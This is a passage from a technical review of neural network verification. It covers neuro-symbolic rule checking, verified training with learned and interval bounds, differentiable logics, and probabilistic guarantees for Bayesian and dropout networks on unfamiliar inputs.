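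Bounding each image separately would also avoid products for the expected error. The error of a sum is never larger than the sum of the individual errors, so adding the expected errors of the separate digits gives a valid upper bound. In the example, this bound is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, while the exact value is 0.82. Each digit's expected error is a label-distance specification with distance |j − i|, so its exponents contain only one logit. The bound ignores cancellation between errors, which matters more in long sums, but for two to four digits it might well work better than relaxing the products. Qin and colleagues do not report trying this approach; they suggest signomial relaxations, which are designed for sums of exponentials like F.

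They also did not compare two networks on digit sums, although they did for the pendulum and label distances. The experiment therefore shows how tight the relaxation is, but gives no evidence that a system with a higher verified share adds better.

### A limit on confidence

Products are a problem even with a single image. Qin and colleagues also tried a specification that rules out complete confidence by requiring the entropy of the network's probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, to be at least E. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. They set E to 0.1, so with natural logarithms, a network that divides its probability between two labels can give the likelier one at most about 98%.

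Let Z be the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Multiplying the specification by Z gives

E·Z + Σ yᵢ·exp(yᵢ) − Z·log Z ≤ 0.

The relaxation first replaces exp(yᵢ) with a new variable and then relaxes the product of that variable and yᵢ with the McCormick inequalities used for the pendulum. Errors from the first step carry over into the second. On an MNIST classifier with 15,880 parameters, the gap was 19.9 points at radius 2/255 and close to 44 at 6/255. The formula in the paper omits the Z before the logarithm. If the code has the same error, these figures are for a slightly different property.

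Mixing 98% of the network's own probabilities with 2% of a uniform distribution over the ten digits enforces this limit without a verifier, since it guarantees an entropy of at least about 0.13 for every input. Neither this change nor the specification makes the network more uncertain specifically about the images it gets wrong.

### Attaching the rules to the network

The digit adder is a neuro-symbolic system, in which a network turns raw input into symbols, such as digits, and fixed rules combine the symbols into an answer. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) verifies such systems by turning the rules into extra layers of the network.

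They compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, which uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn the network's probabilities into the probability of each answer. For example, if pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the first and second images show the digit i, the probability that the sum is 2 is p₀q₂ + p₁q₁ + p₂q₀. The network and circuit together form a single computation, so an existing verifier can propagate interval bounds from the pixels to the final probability. *The CAISAR Platform* similarly combines chained networks and the arithmetic between them into one network.

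Intervals can be loose in the circuit as well. One of their examples requires a car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that its decision obeys the rule is

P(brake) + P(accelerate)·(1 − P(red light))·(1 − P(car in front)).

Suppose the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the probability of accelerating is between 0.1 and 0.4. Let the probability of a red light be 0.3 and the probability of a car in front be 0.1. Intervals allow braking and accelerating to both take their highest probabilities, which gives an impossible probability of 1.15. Since the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1, the true maximum is 0.96.

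In the main experiment, Manginas and colleagues added between two and six MNIST digits. The specification requires the correct sum to stay the most probable one, so an error of 1 counts as much as an error of 9. Their convolutional network recognizes single digits with 98% accuracy and had no special training to make it verifiable. They compared intervals throughout with a hybrid that uses intervals for the network and a solver to find exact bounds through the circuit. At a radius of 0.001, the two methods proved the property for these shares of the test set:

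| Digits added | Intervals throughout | Solver for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The circuit adds very little looseness here. The shares in the last column almost exactly match those expected if each digit passed 95.2% of the time and a sum passed only when all its digits did. The decline therefore comes mostly from having more digits that can fail. These results don't contradict those of Qin and colleagues, because the property is different and the perturbations are much smaller. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a radius of 0.001 is about an eighth of 2/255.

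The interval method was far faster than the alternatives. At a radius of 0.01, the hybrid could not finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, even though its solver could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used only one. Marabou, a complete verifier, could not handle the softmax, and averaged 314 seconds per image on the digit classifier alone. Manginas and colleagues also prove that a decision version of the exact problem is complete for NP^PP, a class believed to be much harder than NP. Roughly, an exact method has to search for the worst combination of probabilities and solve a hard counting problem for each candidate.

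Manginas and colleagues then applied the braking rule to 3,143 frames of dashcam video, using one six-layer network to detect red lights and cars and another to choose between braking and accelerating. The method took about 0.09 seconds per frame. It proved that the system would keep obeying the rule for 96.82% of test frames at a radius of 0.00001, 82.64% at 0.0001, 6.21% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest radius is only about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so no other 8-bit image lies inside the boxes. They expect verified training to help considerably. They don't report searching for counterexamples, so it is unclear how many of the failed proofs reflect real violations of the rule.

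The rule also compares the two networks only with each other. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the car runs the light even though the system satisfies the rule.

Rules can make a system more robust when its inputs carry overlapping information, but no digit in a sum helps to correct another. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) studies systems in which several networks act as sensors and a probabilistic model combines their outputs using known relations between them. On one image dataset, the certified robustness of the whole system stayed above 50% even when an attacker altered the inputs of half the sensors.

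The counting problem remains an obstacle. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that compiled circuits can grow exponentially and describes exact probabilistic certification as particularly demanding. *DPNL* (2026) stops the calculation early and returns proven lower and upper bounds on an answer's probability, but only for one fixed input. *Casper* (2026) tests sums of up to 1,024 digits, far more than Manginas and colleagues could verify, and measures how often the predicted digits add up to the predicted sum. However, the test involves no perturbations, and wrong digits can still add up to the predicted sum.

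### Deriving the network's specification from the system's

Another approach keeps the rules out of the verifier. One first works out a simple property of the network that would make the whole system safe, then proves that property separately. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this for a simulated car in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the center of the road is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the latest reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The property they need is

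|c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

The expression 2x₀ − x₁ is where the car would be next if it moved as far as it did in the last step. The network must cancel this to within 1.25. Sensor errors can add at most 0.75, because x₀ counts twice, and the change in the wind can add at most 1. The car's next position is therefore less than 3 from the center, and the next reading is less than 3.25. The property then applies again at the following step, so a car that starts safely never leaves the road.

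Daggitt and colleagues check this argument in a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. A neural network verifier checks the network's property, which is linear and covers a full box of two inputs instead of small boxes around test examples. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a similar division of the proof. Tools that analyze the network and its surroundings together usually give guarantees only for a limited time and slow down quickly as that time grows. Daggitt and colleagues also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe indefinitely, using a continuous-time model.

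The car's proof relies on the sensor being accurate to within 0.25. If the reading comes from a network that processes camera images, someone has to justify that bound for every image the camera might produce. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists several ways to make this easier for runway landing and lane tracking, such as simplifying the vision network or modeling how the camera forms an image. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates a bound on the perception error from data and analyzes the rest of the system symbolically. The bound depends on the system's state because the vision network is more accurate in some situations than in others. The resulting safety guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

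## Training a network together with a learned verifier

The proofs for the braking rule failed for all but tiny changes to the image, and an engineer cannot tell from a failed proof how to change the weights. Verified training includes the specification in the training process, so that the network learns both to fit its data and to satisfy the specification in a way that can be proved.

One way to train a verifiable network is to run a verifier at every training step and adjust the weights to lower its bound. With the Lagrangian dual from the section on monotonicity, this requires solving an optimization problem for every example at every step, which takes too long. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by training a second network to predict the solution.

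### Two networks and one loss

The first network, the predictor, does the task, such as labeling images. The second, the verifier, outputs dual variables, the multipliers that turn the Lagrangian relaxation into a bound on the predictor's worst violation. Write ζ for that bound. Training adjusts both networks to minimize

(1 − κ)·ℓ + κ·log(1 + ζ),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss for wrong predictions and κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the specification.

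The printed formula can't be quite right, because a proof succeeds when ζ is zero or less, but the logarithm is undefined when ζ is −1 or less. The intended term is probably log(1 + e^ζ), a common smooth penalty that shrinks toward zero as ζ decreases.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a batch of labeled examples.
2. Give the predictor's neuron values and the correct labels to the verifier, which outputs dual variables for each example.
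3. Compute ζ for each example, and then the loss.
4. Adjust the verifier's weights to lower the loss, which tightens the bound.
5. Adjust the predictor's weights to lower the loss, which makes the predictor more accurate and easier to verify.

Dvijotham and colleagues had to start with a perturbation radius of zero and raise it steadily over the first half of training. On two of their three datasets they set κ to 1, which removes the ordinary loss. The predictor still learns to classify because the box around each example contains that example, so a proof that every input in the box gets the right label covers the example too.

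An engineer still has to specify the property, and the verifier only learns to find dual variables that help prove it. The method covers any property that is linear in the outputs, including monotonicity, but Dvijotham and colleagues tested only robustness.

### Why the verifier can make mistakes

A proof can rely on a neural network's approximate outputs here because any dual variables give a valid bound. A badly trained verifier only makes the bound looser. This wouldn't work with every method. Wong and Kolter's dual variables, for example, must satisfy certain constraints to be valid, and a network's approximate output could violate them.

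The approach also relies on the best dual variables following some pattern across examples. In the absolute-value network, the multipliers of −1/2 that gave the exact maximum on [−1, 1] also give it on every other interval of inputs, so a verifier that had learned them would never have to solve the optimization problem again. In larger networks, the best values generally differ between examples, and the verifier has to learn how they depend on the example.

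Dvijotham and colleagues tried three designs for the verifier. One, the constant verifier, always outputs zero, which leaves plain interval bounds on the logits. Nothing in this verifier is learned.

The direct verifier has a separate small network for each layer of the predictor. Each small network takes its layer's inputs and the correct label, and outputs that layer's dual variables. This design ignores a dependence between layers, since each term of the bound can involve the dual variables of two neighboring layers.

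Dynamic programming could in principle handle such a chain by working backward from the output to find the best continuation at each layer, then forward to choose the values. The exact calculation is usually impractical, so the backward-forward verifier imitates it with two series of small networks. The first passes a summary from the output back toward the input, and the second uses these summaries to choose the dual variables layer by layer.

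### How much the learned part added

Dvijotham and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They report the verified error, which is 100% minus the verification bound. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Ordinary error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
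| MNIST, 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Training was also faster, taking 6 minutes instead of 5 hours to match Wong and Kolter's result on MNIST. Dvijotham and colleagues put the speed-up at roughly 25-fold after allowing for their better graphics card. They believed the CIFAR-10 result was the first useful verified bound on that dataset, but the network mislabeled more than half of the unaltered images, compared with 26.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

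The comparison of the three designs shows how much of this came from learning the dual variables. These verified errors use the verifier's outputs directly, with κ set to 1 throughout:

| Verifier | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.00% | 45.92% | 72.21% |
| Direct | 4.44% | 42.93% | 70.79% |
| Backward-forward | 4.72% | 41.52% | 71.36% |

The best learned verifier improved on plain interval bounds by 0.56 percentage points on MNIST, 1.42 on CIFAR-10, and a larger 4.4 on SVHN. On MNIST, even the constant verifier beat Wong and Kolter's result. On SVHN, the learned verifier's own bounds gave 41.52%, slightly worse than Wong and Kolter's 40.67%. The 37.56% in the first table comes from a more thorough verification, after training, of what appears to be the same network.

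So most of the benefit came from training against a bound at all, and a crude bound was nearly good enough.

### Dropping the learned verifier

Five months later, Gowal and colleagues, largely the same team, built on this result by training with interval bounds alone and improving the rest of the training procedure.

The method uses intervals to compute the worst-case logits, with the correct label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound. It applies the ordinary classification loss to these logits and adds the result to the loss on the unaltered image. The weight on the worst-case loss rises from zero to one half during training, and the perturbation radius also starts at zero.

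They also tightened the bound by merging the last layer with the specification. Suppose the last hidden neuron has a value h between 0 and 1, the correct label's logit is h + 0.5, and a wrong label's logit is h. If the verifier bounds each logit separately, the bounds allow the wrong label's logit to be 1 while the correct label's is 0.5. If it subtracts the two formulas first, h cancels, and the correct label's logit is always higher by 0.5.

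On a small MNIST network, training with a learned verifier took 3.5 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 2 minutes for a newer version of Wong and Kolter's method. This speed made it practical to train networks with up to 17 million parameters and to try many more settings.

The verified error fell to 2.23% on MNIST and 67.96% on CIFAR-10, at almost the same radii as before. On SVHN it was 37.60%, no better than with predictor-verifier training. An exact solver that ran for up to 10 minutes per image also helped lower these figures. With interval bounds alone, the verified errors were 2.92% on MNIST, 68.44% on CIFAR-10 and 39.35% on SVHN. The constant verifier had used nearly the same kind of bound, and its errors were higher, at 5.00%, 72.21% and 45.92%. On all three datasets, larger networks and better training therefore reduced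 verified error more than the learned verifier had.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation normally lets a verifier prove more, and in 2019 Kohli and colleagues still expected the next step to be learning to compute tighter bounds. One explanation cited in the 2026 paper is that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimize. The initial looseness of intervals also matters less because the network adapts to them during training.

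Interval training did not make verification practical for realistic images. Gowal and colleagues used it to train a network to assign one of 1,000 labels to ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The network's verified error was 93.87% when each pixel value could change by up to one step. Its ordinary error was 84.04%, compared with 48.84% for a network with standard training.

### The cost in accuracy today

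Progress since then has been slow at large radii. For changes of up to 8 steps per pixel on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues proved robustness for 32.04% of test images in 2018. The method of Melis and colleagues reached 35.84% in 2026, with an ordinary accuracy of 53.69%, compared with 35.28% and 48.51% for carefully tuned interval training. Progress is clearer at 2 steps per pixel, where their method proved robustness for 65.08% of test images with an ordinary accuracy of 79.21%, compared with 55.99% and 67.49% for interval training.

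Most recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training, which searches for an input that fools the network and trains on it. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network this way. A second network then learns to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images, while a small term in the loss keeps its interval bounds tight. This combined loss is not a valid bound on the worst case, but the proofs are still sound because a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, produces them after training.

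At the larger radius, the teacher has an accuracy of 73.55% and withstands attacks on 41.99% of images. But the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first 10 images, given 1,000 seconds for each. The second network withstands attacks on 36.69% of images, and the verifier proves robustness for 35.84%. A perfect verifier could therefore add less than one percentage point, so the bounds are already tight for this network. The remaining problem is its ordinary accuracy, which is about 20 points lower than the teacher's.

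Some of the reported progress may not be real. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that researchers usually report one setting per method, although every method can trade accuracy for provability. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs and found that earlier comparisons had tuned the older methods poorly. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP, which mixes interval and linear bounds, gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy at the smaller CIFAR-10 perturbation radius. At the larger radius, they found only marginal improvements since interval training began.

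Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set. They followed it in their main comparison so that their figures would be comparable with earlier work. When they chose settings on separate images, every method did worse, so the published figures overstate how well these networks handle new data.

A different architecture helps more than another loss function. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet is provably robust on 40.39% of images at the larger radius and has an accuracy of 54.84%. Its design guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), concerns networks with a similar limit but billions of parameters.

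### Learned certificates and machine-written bounding rules

None of the methods that Melis and colleagues compare uses a network to predict dual variables. The broader idea, in which a learned system proposes a proof and a fixed procedure checks it, is still used elsewhere.

In control engineering, a neural network can be the certificate, as with the barrier certificates for road traffic in the section on monotonicity. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains such networks to show that a system reaches a target, avoids unsafe states, or both. These certificates are riskier than dual variables because a poor barrier function may be wrong. Earlier work therefore used logic solvers to check the learned function.

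Language models can also write the rules that a verifier uses. Every new activation function needs a rule like the triangle relaxation for ReLU, and experts usually derive it by hand. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025), a language model proposes a rule, and a solver tries to prove it sound for every possible range of inputs. If the proof fails, the model receives the solver's counterexample and a score for how badly the rule failed, then writes another rule.

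This produced a sound rule for HardSigmoid, a function made of three straight pieces, for which Gu and colleagues knew of no earlier rule that was sound in general. GPT-5 found one without needing any counterexamples, while GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed feedback. All four models are old, so current ones would probably need less help.

The solver can't handle smooth functions such as GELU, which is common in language models, so Gu and colleagues checked those rules by hand. Their description of the GELU rule wrongly assumes that GELU never decreases, and so uses its values at the two ends of a range as bounds. In fact, GELU decreases until the input reaches about −0.75, then increases. On the range from −2 to −0.1, it is about −0.046 at both ends but falls to about −0.17 in between, so a verifier that used these bounds could "prove" false statements. This kind of failure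 is impossible with dual variables, so machine-written rules need a reliable automatic check much more than a learned verifier does.

### Training from logical formulas

Verified training needs a bound that is quick to compute and easy to differentiate, which limits the properties it can cover. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* contrasts verified training with differentiable logics, which can express a far wider range of properties but give weaker guarantees.

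A differentiable logic translates a formula into a penalty. In DL2, one of the first designed for neural networks, the requirement a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), which is zero when the requirement holds and grows with the violation. Training searches each input set for a point with a high penalty, then adjusts the weights to reduce that penalty. Logics differ in how they translate "and", "or" and "not", and it is unclear which logic suits training best, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026).

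Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, applied this to a controller for a gliding drone. One rule requires the controller to pitch the drone down when it is far above its intended path. With ordinary training, a search for violations found none in 34.38% of cases. Training with DL2 raised this share to 98.44% but nearly doubled the controller's prediction error. Another rule limits how fast the output may change. Training for it raised the share of cases with no violation found from zero to 93.75% and multiplied the error by six, to about 18% of the controller's output range.

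These figures come from random samples and attacks, so none of them is a proof. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that such methods give almost no formal guarantees. DL2 has a theorem that a formula holds exactly when its penalty is zero, but Capucci, Atkey and colleagues object in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) that the penalty never reaches exactly zero in practice.

A follow-up did run a complete verifier after training. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, tested a new logic, QLL, which changes how penalties combine. If a formula requires two things at once, its violation is naturally the larger of the two violations, a and b. But training on max(a, b) improves only the worse one and ignores the other. QLL instead uses

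(1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

which is close to the maximum for large p but always responds to both. With p = 5, a = 1 and b = 0.9, about 62% of the adjustment goes to a and 38% to b.

One of their tests resembles Zhang and Evans's work on harmful mistakes. For a picture of clothing, the correct label must outscore every type of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The images come from Fashion-MNIST, and the perturbation radius is 0.1. Marabou, the verifier, had 30 seconds per image, and the cases missing from the last two columns timed out:

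| Training | Accuracy | Attack finds no violation | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 79.2% |
| DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% | 39.2% |
| QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 0.8% |

STL is another logic, adapted from one for signals that change over time. The attack found violations in the DL2 networks for only 0.2% of images, but Marabou found them for about a third of the images it checked. One likely reason is that DL2's penalty is flat wherever the property holds, so a search that starts at such a point has no direction to follow. Anyone who relied on the attack would have judged the DL2 networks slightly safer than the QLL ones.

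QLL was less successful in other tests. In one, a network was given pictures of a die and had to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. Marabou proved this for 14.7% of images after training with QLL and for at most 10.6% with the other logics. For ordinary robustness on MNIST at radius 0.2, QLL reached 46.0%, DL2 10.4%, and the rest zero. The 46.0% is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 23 points, so a single run could give a very different result.

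Gowal and colleagues had proved robustness for 95.5% of MNIST images at the same radius in 2018, using only interval bounds. The gap is large, although the networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Verified training looks like the better choice for properties it can express, and researchers have already used it for some properties beyond robustness. Zhang and Evans used it to limit harmful mistakes, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, cites 2024 work that applies it to stable controllers. Liu and colleagues' monotone networks show that training with a simple penalty can also lead to a proof if an exact solver checks the result.

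Interval training may also work for the dice property. If one face's logit has a lower bound above zero and the opposite face's logit has an upper bound below zero, the network predicts exactly one of them throughout the box. Both bounds are easy to compute and differentiate, so a network could be trained on them directly. Flinkow and colleagues suggested in their 2025 paper that future work should add verified training to their framework, but they did not test the combination in either of their two papers.

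## Doubt on unfamiliar inputs: proving properties of probabilities

All the networks described so far are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. Bayesian and dropout networks are random by design. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and a dropout network switches off a random selection of neurons each time it runs. Both predict by averaging over the random possibilities. When different draws favor different labels, the average spreads probability over several labels, which indicates doubt. Doubt is most useful on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a digit classifier given a letter can only answer with a digit, so it should at least not assign a high probability to any digit.

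A property of a random network rarely holds for every possible draw. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, point out that a Gaussian random number can take any value, and an extreme one can make a model produce garbage. They therefore ask for less. If z stands for the random numbers and F for the violation, a linear function of the output, the specification is

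P(F > 0) ≤ ε for every input x in S.

An attacker may choose x but has no control over z.

The method restricts z to a box. Inside the box, the Lagrangian dual from the section on monotonicity gives an upper bound on F that is linear in z, and the probability that a linear function of Gaussian numbers exceeds zero has a simple formula. The method then adds the probability that z falls outside the box. Suppose z is a single random number and the dual gives the bound F ≤ z − 3 whenever z is between −4 and 4. The probability that z exceeds 3 is 0.135%, and the probability that it falls outside the box is 0.006%, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.141%. A wider box leaves out less probability but loosens the dual bound, so gradient descent chooses the box together with the multipliers.

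They tested this on a neural process, a model that takes a few known points on a curve and produces random curves that could pass through them. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never fall. For each input interval of width 0.02, they computed lower and upper limits that hold for the output with a probability of at least 99%. Both limits generally rise with the input, as they should. But this does not prove that the curves never fall, because a curve can fall while staying between two rising limits. The 99% applies to each interval separately, so the chance that a curve crosses a limit somewhere could be well above 1%.

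### Multipliers that are functions

In that method, the random numbers enter only at the first layer. A Bayesian network has random weights in every layer, and these multiply the values from the previous layer. A later DeepMind paper that Dvijotham also co-wrote, *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), handles this case with a method called the functional Lagrangian. Its specifications restrict the output distribution and must hold for every input distribution in a given set. An ordinary box of inputs is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one point.

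The ordinary dual attaches a multiplier to the equation that gives a layer's output from its input. A random layer has no such equation, since one input can lead to many outputs. The input determines only how likely each output value is, so there is one equation for every value y the layer could produce. Each equation needs its own multiplier, and together these multipliers form a function, λ(y).

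A small problem shows what the function does. Let w be random noise between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero and an otherwise unknown distribution. How large can the mean of ReLU(w) be? The range alone gives a bound of 1. Now take λ(w) = w/2. Its mean is zero, so subtracting it leaves the answer unchanged:

E[ReLU(w)] = E[ReLU(w) − w/2] ≤ max (ReLU(w) − w/2) = 1/2.

Here E stands for the mean, and the maximum is over all w from −1 to 1. The expression inside the maximum equals |w|/2, which is at most 1/2. No better bound is possible, because if w is −1 or 1 with equal probability, ReLU(w) is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

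Any other function would also have given a valid bound, as long as one adds its largest possible mean back at the end. The functions λ(w) = 0 and λ(w) = w both give 1 again. In a deep network, each layer gets its own function. The dual adds the mean of λ over the layer's random outputs and subtracts λ at the value that the next layer receives. In any real run of the network, these two terms have the same mean, so they cancel for any choice of function. Berrada and colleagues prove that the dual is therefore never below the true worst case. The dual also splits into a separate maximization for each layer. Because a mean never exceeds a maximum, the maximization at each hidden layer only has to search over single values instead of distributions.

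They also prove that the best functions give the exact answer when the specification limits a mean. These functions can be written down by working backward from the output, where λ is the violation itself. At every earlier layer, λ(y) is the mean violation that the rest of the network will produce if this layer's value is y. The hidden layers' terms then all vanish, leaving only the original problem. The exact functions are useless in practice because finding them requires knowing what the rest of the network does from every possible starting value.

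Berrada and colleagues therefore mostly use linear functions, λ(y) = θ·y, for which the hidden layers' maximizations have simple formulas. In a deterministic network, these functions give exactly the dual from 2018. In a random network, the formulas contain only the mean of each weight, so the spread of the weights affects the result only through the lower and upper bounds on the neurons.

With a linear λ, we also use only the mean of the noise. Suppose we know that the standard deviation of w in the example is at most 0.2. We can use this by including a square term, as in λ(w) = w/2 + 1.25w². The mean of λ(w) is at most 1.25 × 0.04 = 0.05, and |w|/2 − 1.25w² is never above 0.05, so the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.1. For noisy inputs, Berrada and colleagues add an exponential instead of a square, because the mean of an exponential depends on the whole shape of the noise.

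In the last step, the verifier maximizes a softmax probability minus a linear function of the logits. It does this exactly, without the secants and tangents used for label distances. At the maximum, each logit is at its lower bound, at its upper bound or somewhere in between, so ten labels give 3^10 = 59,049 cases. A cluster of processors can check these in milliseconds. With 100 labels there would be about 5 × 10^47 cases, so the verifier would need a relaxation.

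### Detecting unfamiliar images

A simple detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the network's confidence, meaning its highest label probability, is below some threshold. The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%.

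Suppose two familiar images get confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.8 and 0.6. The familiar image has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Now suppose an attacker can alter the unfamiliar images slightly to raise their confidences, and the verifier can only prove that these stay below 0.95 and 0.85. The familiar image is then certain to have the higher confidence in only one pair, 0.9 against 0.85, so the guaranteed AUC is 25%. As *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) explains, the true worst-case AUC lies between the guaranteed AUC and the adversarial AUC, which uses the highest confidences that an actual attack finds.

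A network can satisfy the entropy limit in the section on digit sums by being unsure about everything. Measuring AUC avoids this weakness, because a network that gives every image the same confidence never ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one, so its guaranteed AUC would be zero.

Berrada and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on EMNIST, which also contains letters. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100. None of the networks had special training to make them verifiable. The baseline pushes bounds through the layers and treats the random weights as if an attacker chose them:

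| Network | Radius | Guaranteed AUC, baseline | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, digits | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, digits | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 88.6% |
| Bayesian, digits | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout, digits | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Dropout, digits | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| Largest dropout, CIFAR | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

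The method raised the guarantee on the largest dropout network from 0% to 29.5% and added about 49 seconds per image to the baseline's 372. This does not prove that the detector is better than guessing, which would require a guarantee above 50%. The true worst case could be anywhere from 29.5% to 67.4%. Only the small Bayesian network, at the two smaller radii, has a detector proven to be better than guessing.

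The setting is also fairly easy. The radius of 0.001 is probably only about a quarter of one brightness step, as in the dashcam test. The dropout in the CIFAR networks affects a single layer of 128 neurons near the output, so most of each network is deterministic.

The attack figures probably overstate the Bayesian network's robustness. Its AUC under attack rises from 86.9% to 88.8% as the radius grows, but a larger radius cannot raise the true worst-case AUC. The attacks at the larger radii probably missed some of the most damaging changes.

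All these guarantees cover only small boxes around 500 test images. Nobody can define the set of all unfamiliar inputs, any more than the set of all reasonable digits, so a proof about letters guarantees nothing about photographs or random patterns.

Networks are easier to certify when they are built or trained for certification. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) describes two methods that do this, GOOD and ProoD, which use bounds similar to interval bound propagation. It reports that at a radius of 8/255, certified defenses still could not compete with adversarial training, which gives no guarantee. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* instead bounds the confidence of any classifier, with no special training, for input changes of limited Euclidean size. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses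 networks whose score, like SortNet's output, never changes by more than the input does, so a guaranteed AUC can be computed from the ordinary scores without running a verifier.

### Bayesian classifiers and noise of unknown shape

Berrada and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness on Bayesian networks for MNIST. Their specification requires the correct label to have the highest probability after averaging over the random weights. Wicker and colleagues had earlier used the probability that a single draw of the weights is safe for every input in the box, which is a stricter requirement and does not match how people use these networks.

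For a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and a radius of 0.025, the share of test images with a proof rose from 60.2% to 74.6%. An attack left 82.8% of images correctly classified, so the verifier missed a true property for at most about 8% of the test images. Deeper networks were much harder to verify. In the paper's largest setting, a network with two layers and 1,024 neurons (either in total or per layer), the share rose only from 39.4% to 42.4%, even though the radius was 25 times smaller.

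One limit that Berrada and colleagues state is that their method needs every random quantity to have a bounded range. The Gaussian weights in this experiment are unbounded, so they cut off each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. A Gaussian weight falls outside that range 0.27% of the time, which in a network with 100,000 weights would be about 270 weights per draw. The proofs therefore apply to the truncated network, not the original. This isn't a problem if the deployed network also uses the truncated weights.

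The results also depend heavily on the bounds for the individual neurons, which a separate method has to supply. When Berrada and colleagues replaced their linear bounds with plain intervals, the 74.6% fell to 57.0%, and better multipliers could not make up for the looser bounds.

Their most unusual experiment concerns noise whose distribution nobody knows exactly. A camera sensor adds random errors to each pixel, and an engineer may know only their range and roughly how they are spread. The proof must then cover every distribution that fits this description. Berrada and colleagues allowed any noise ω between −0.04 and 0.04 that satisfies

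E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every number t, with σ = 0.1.

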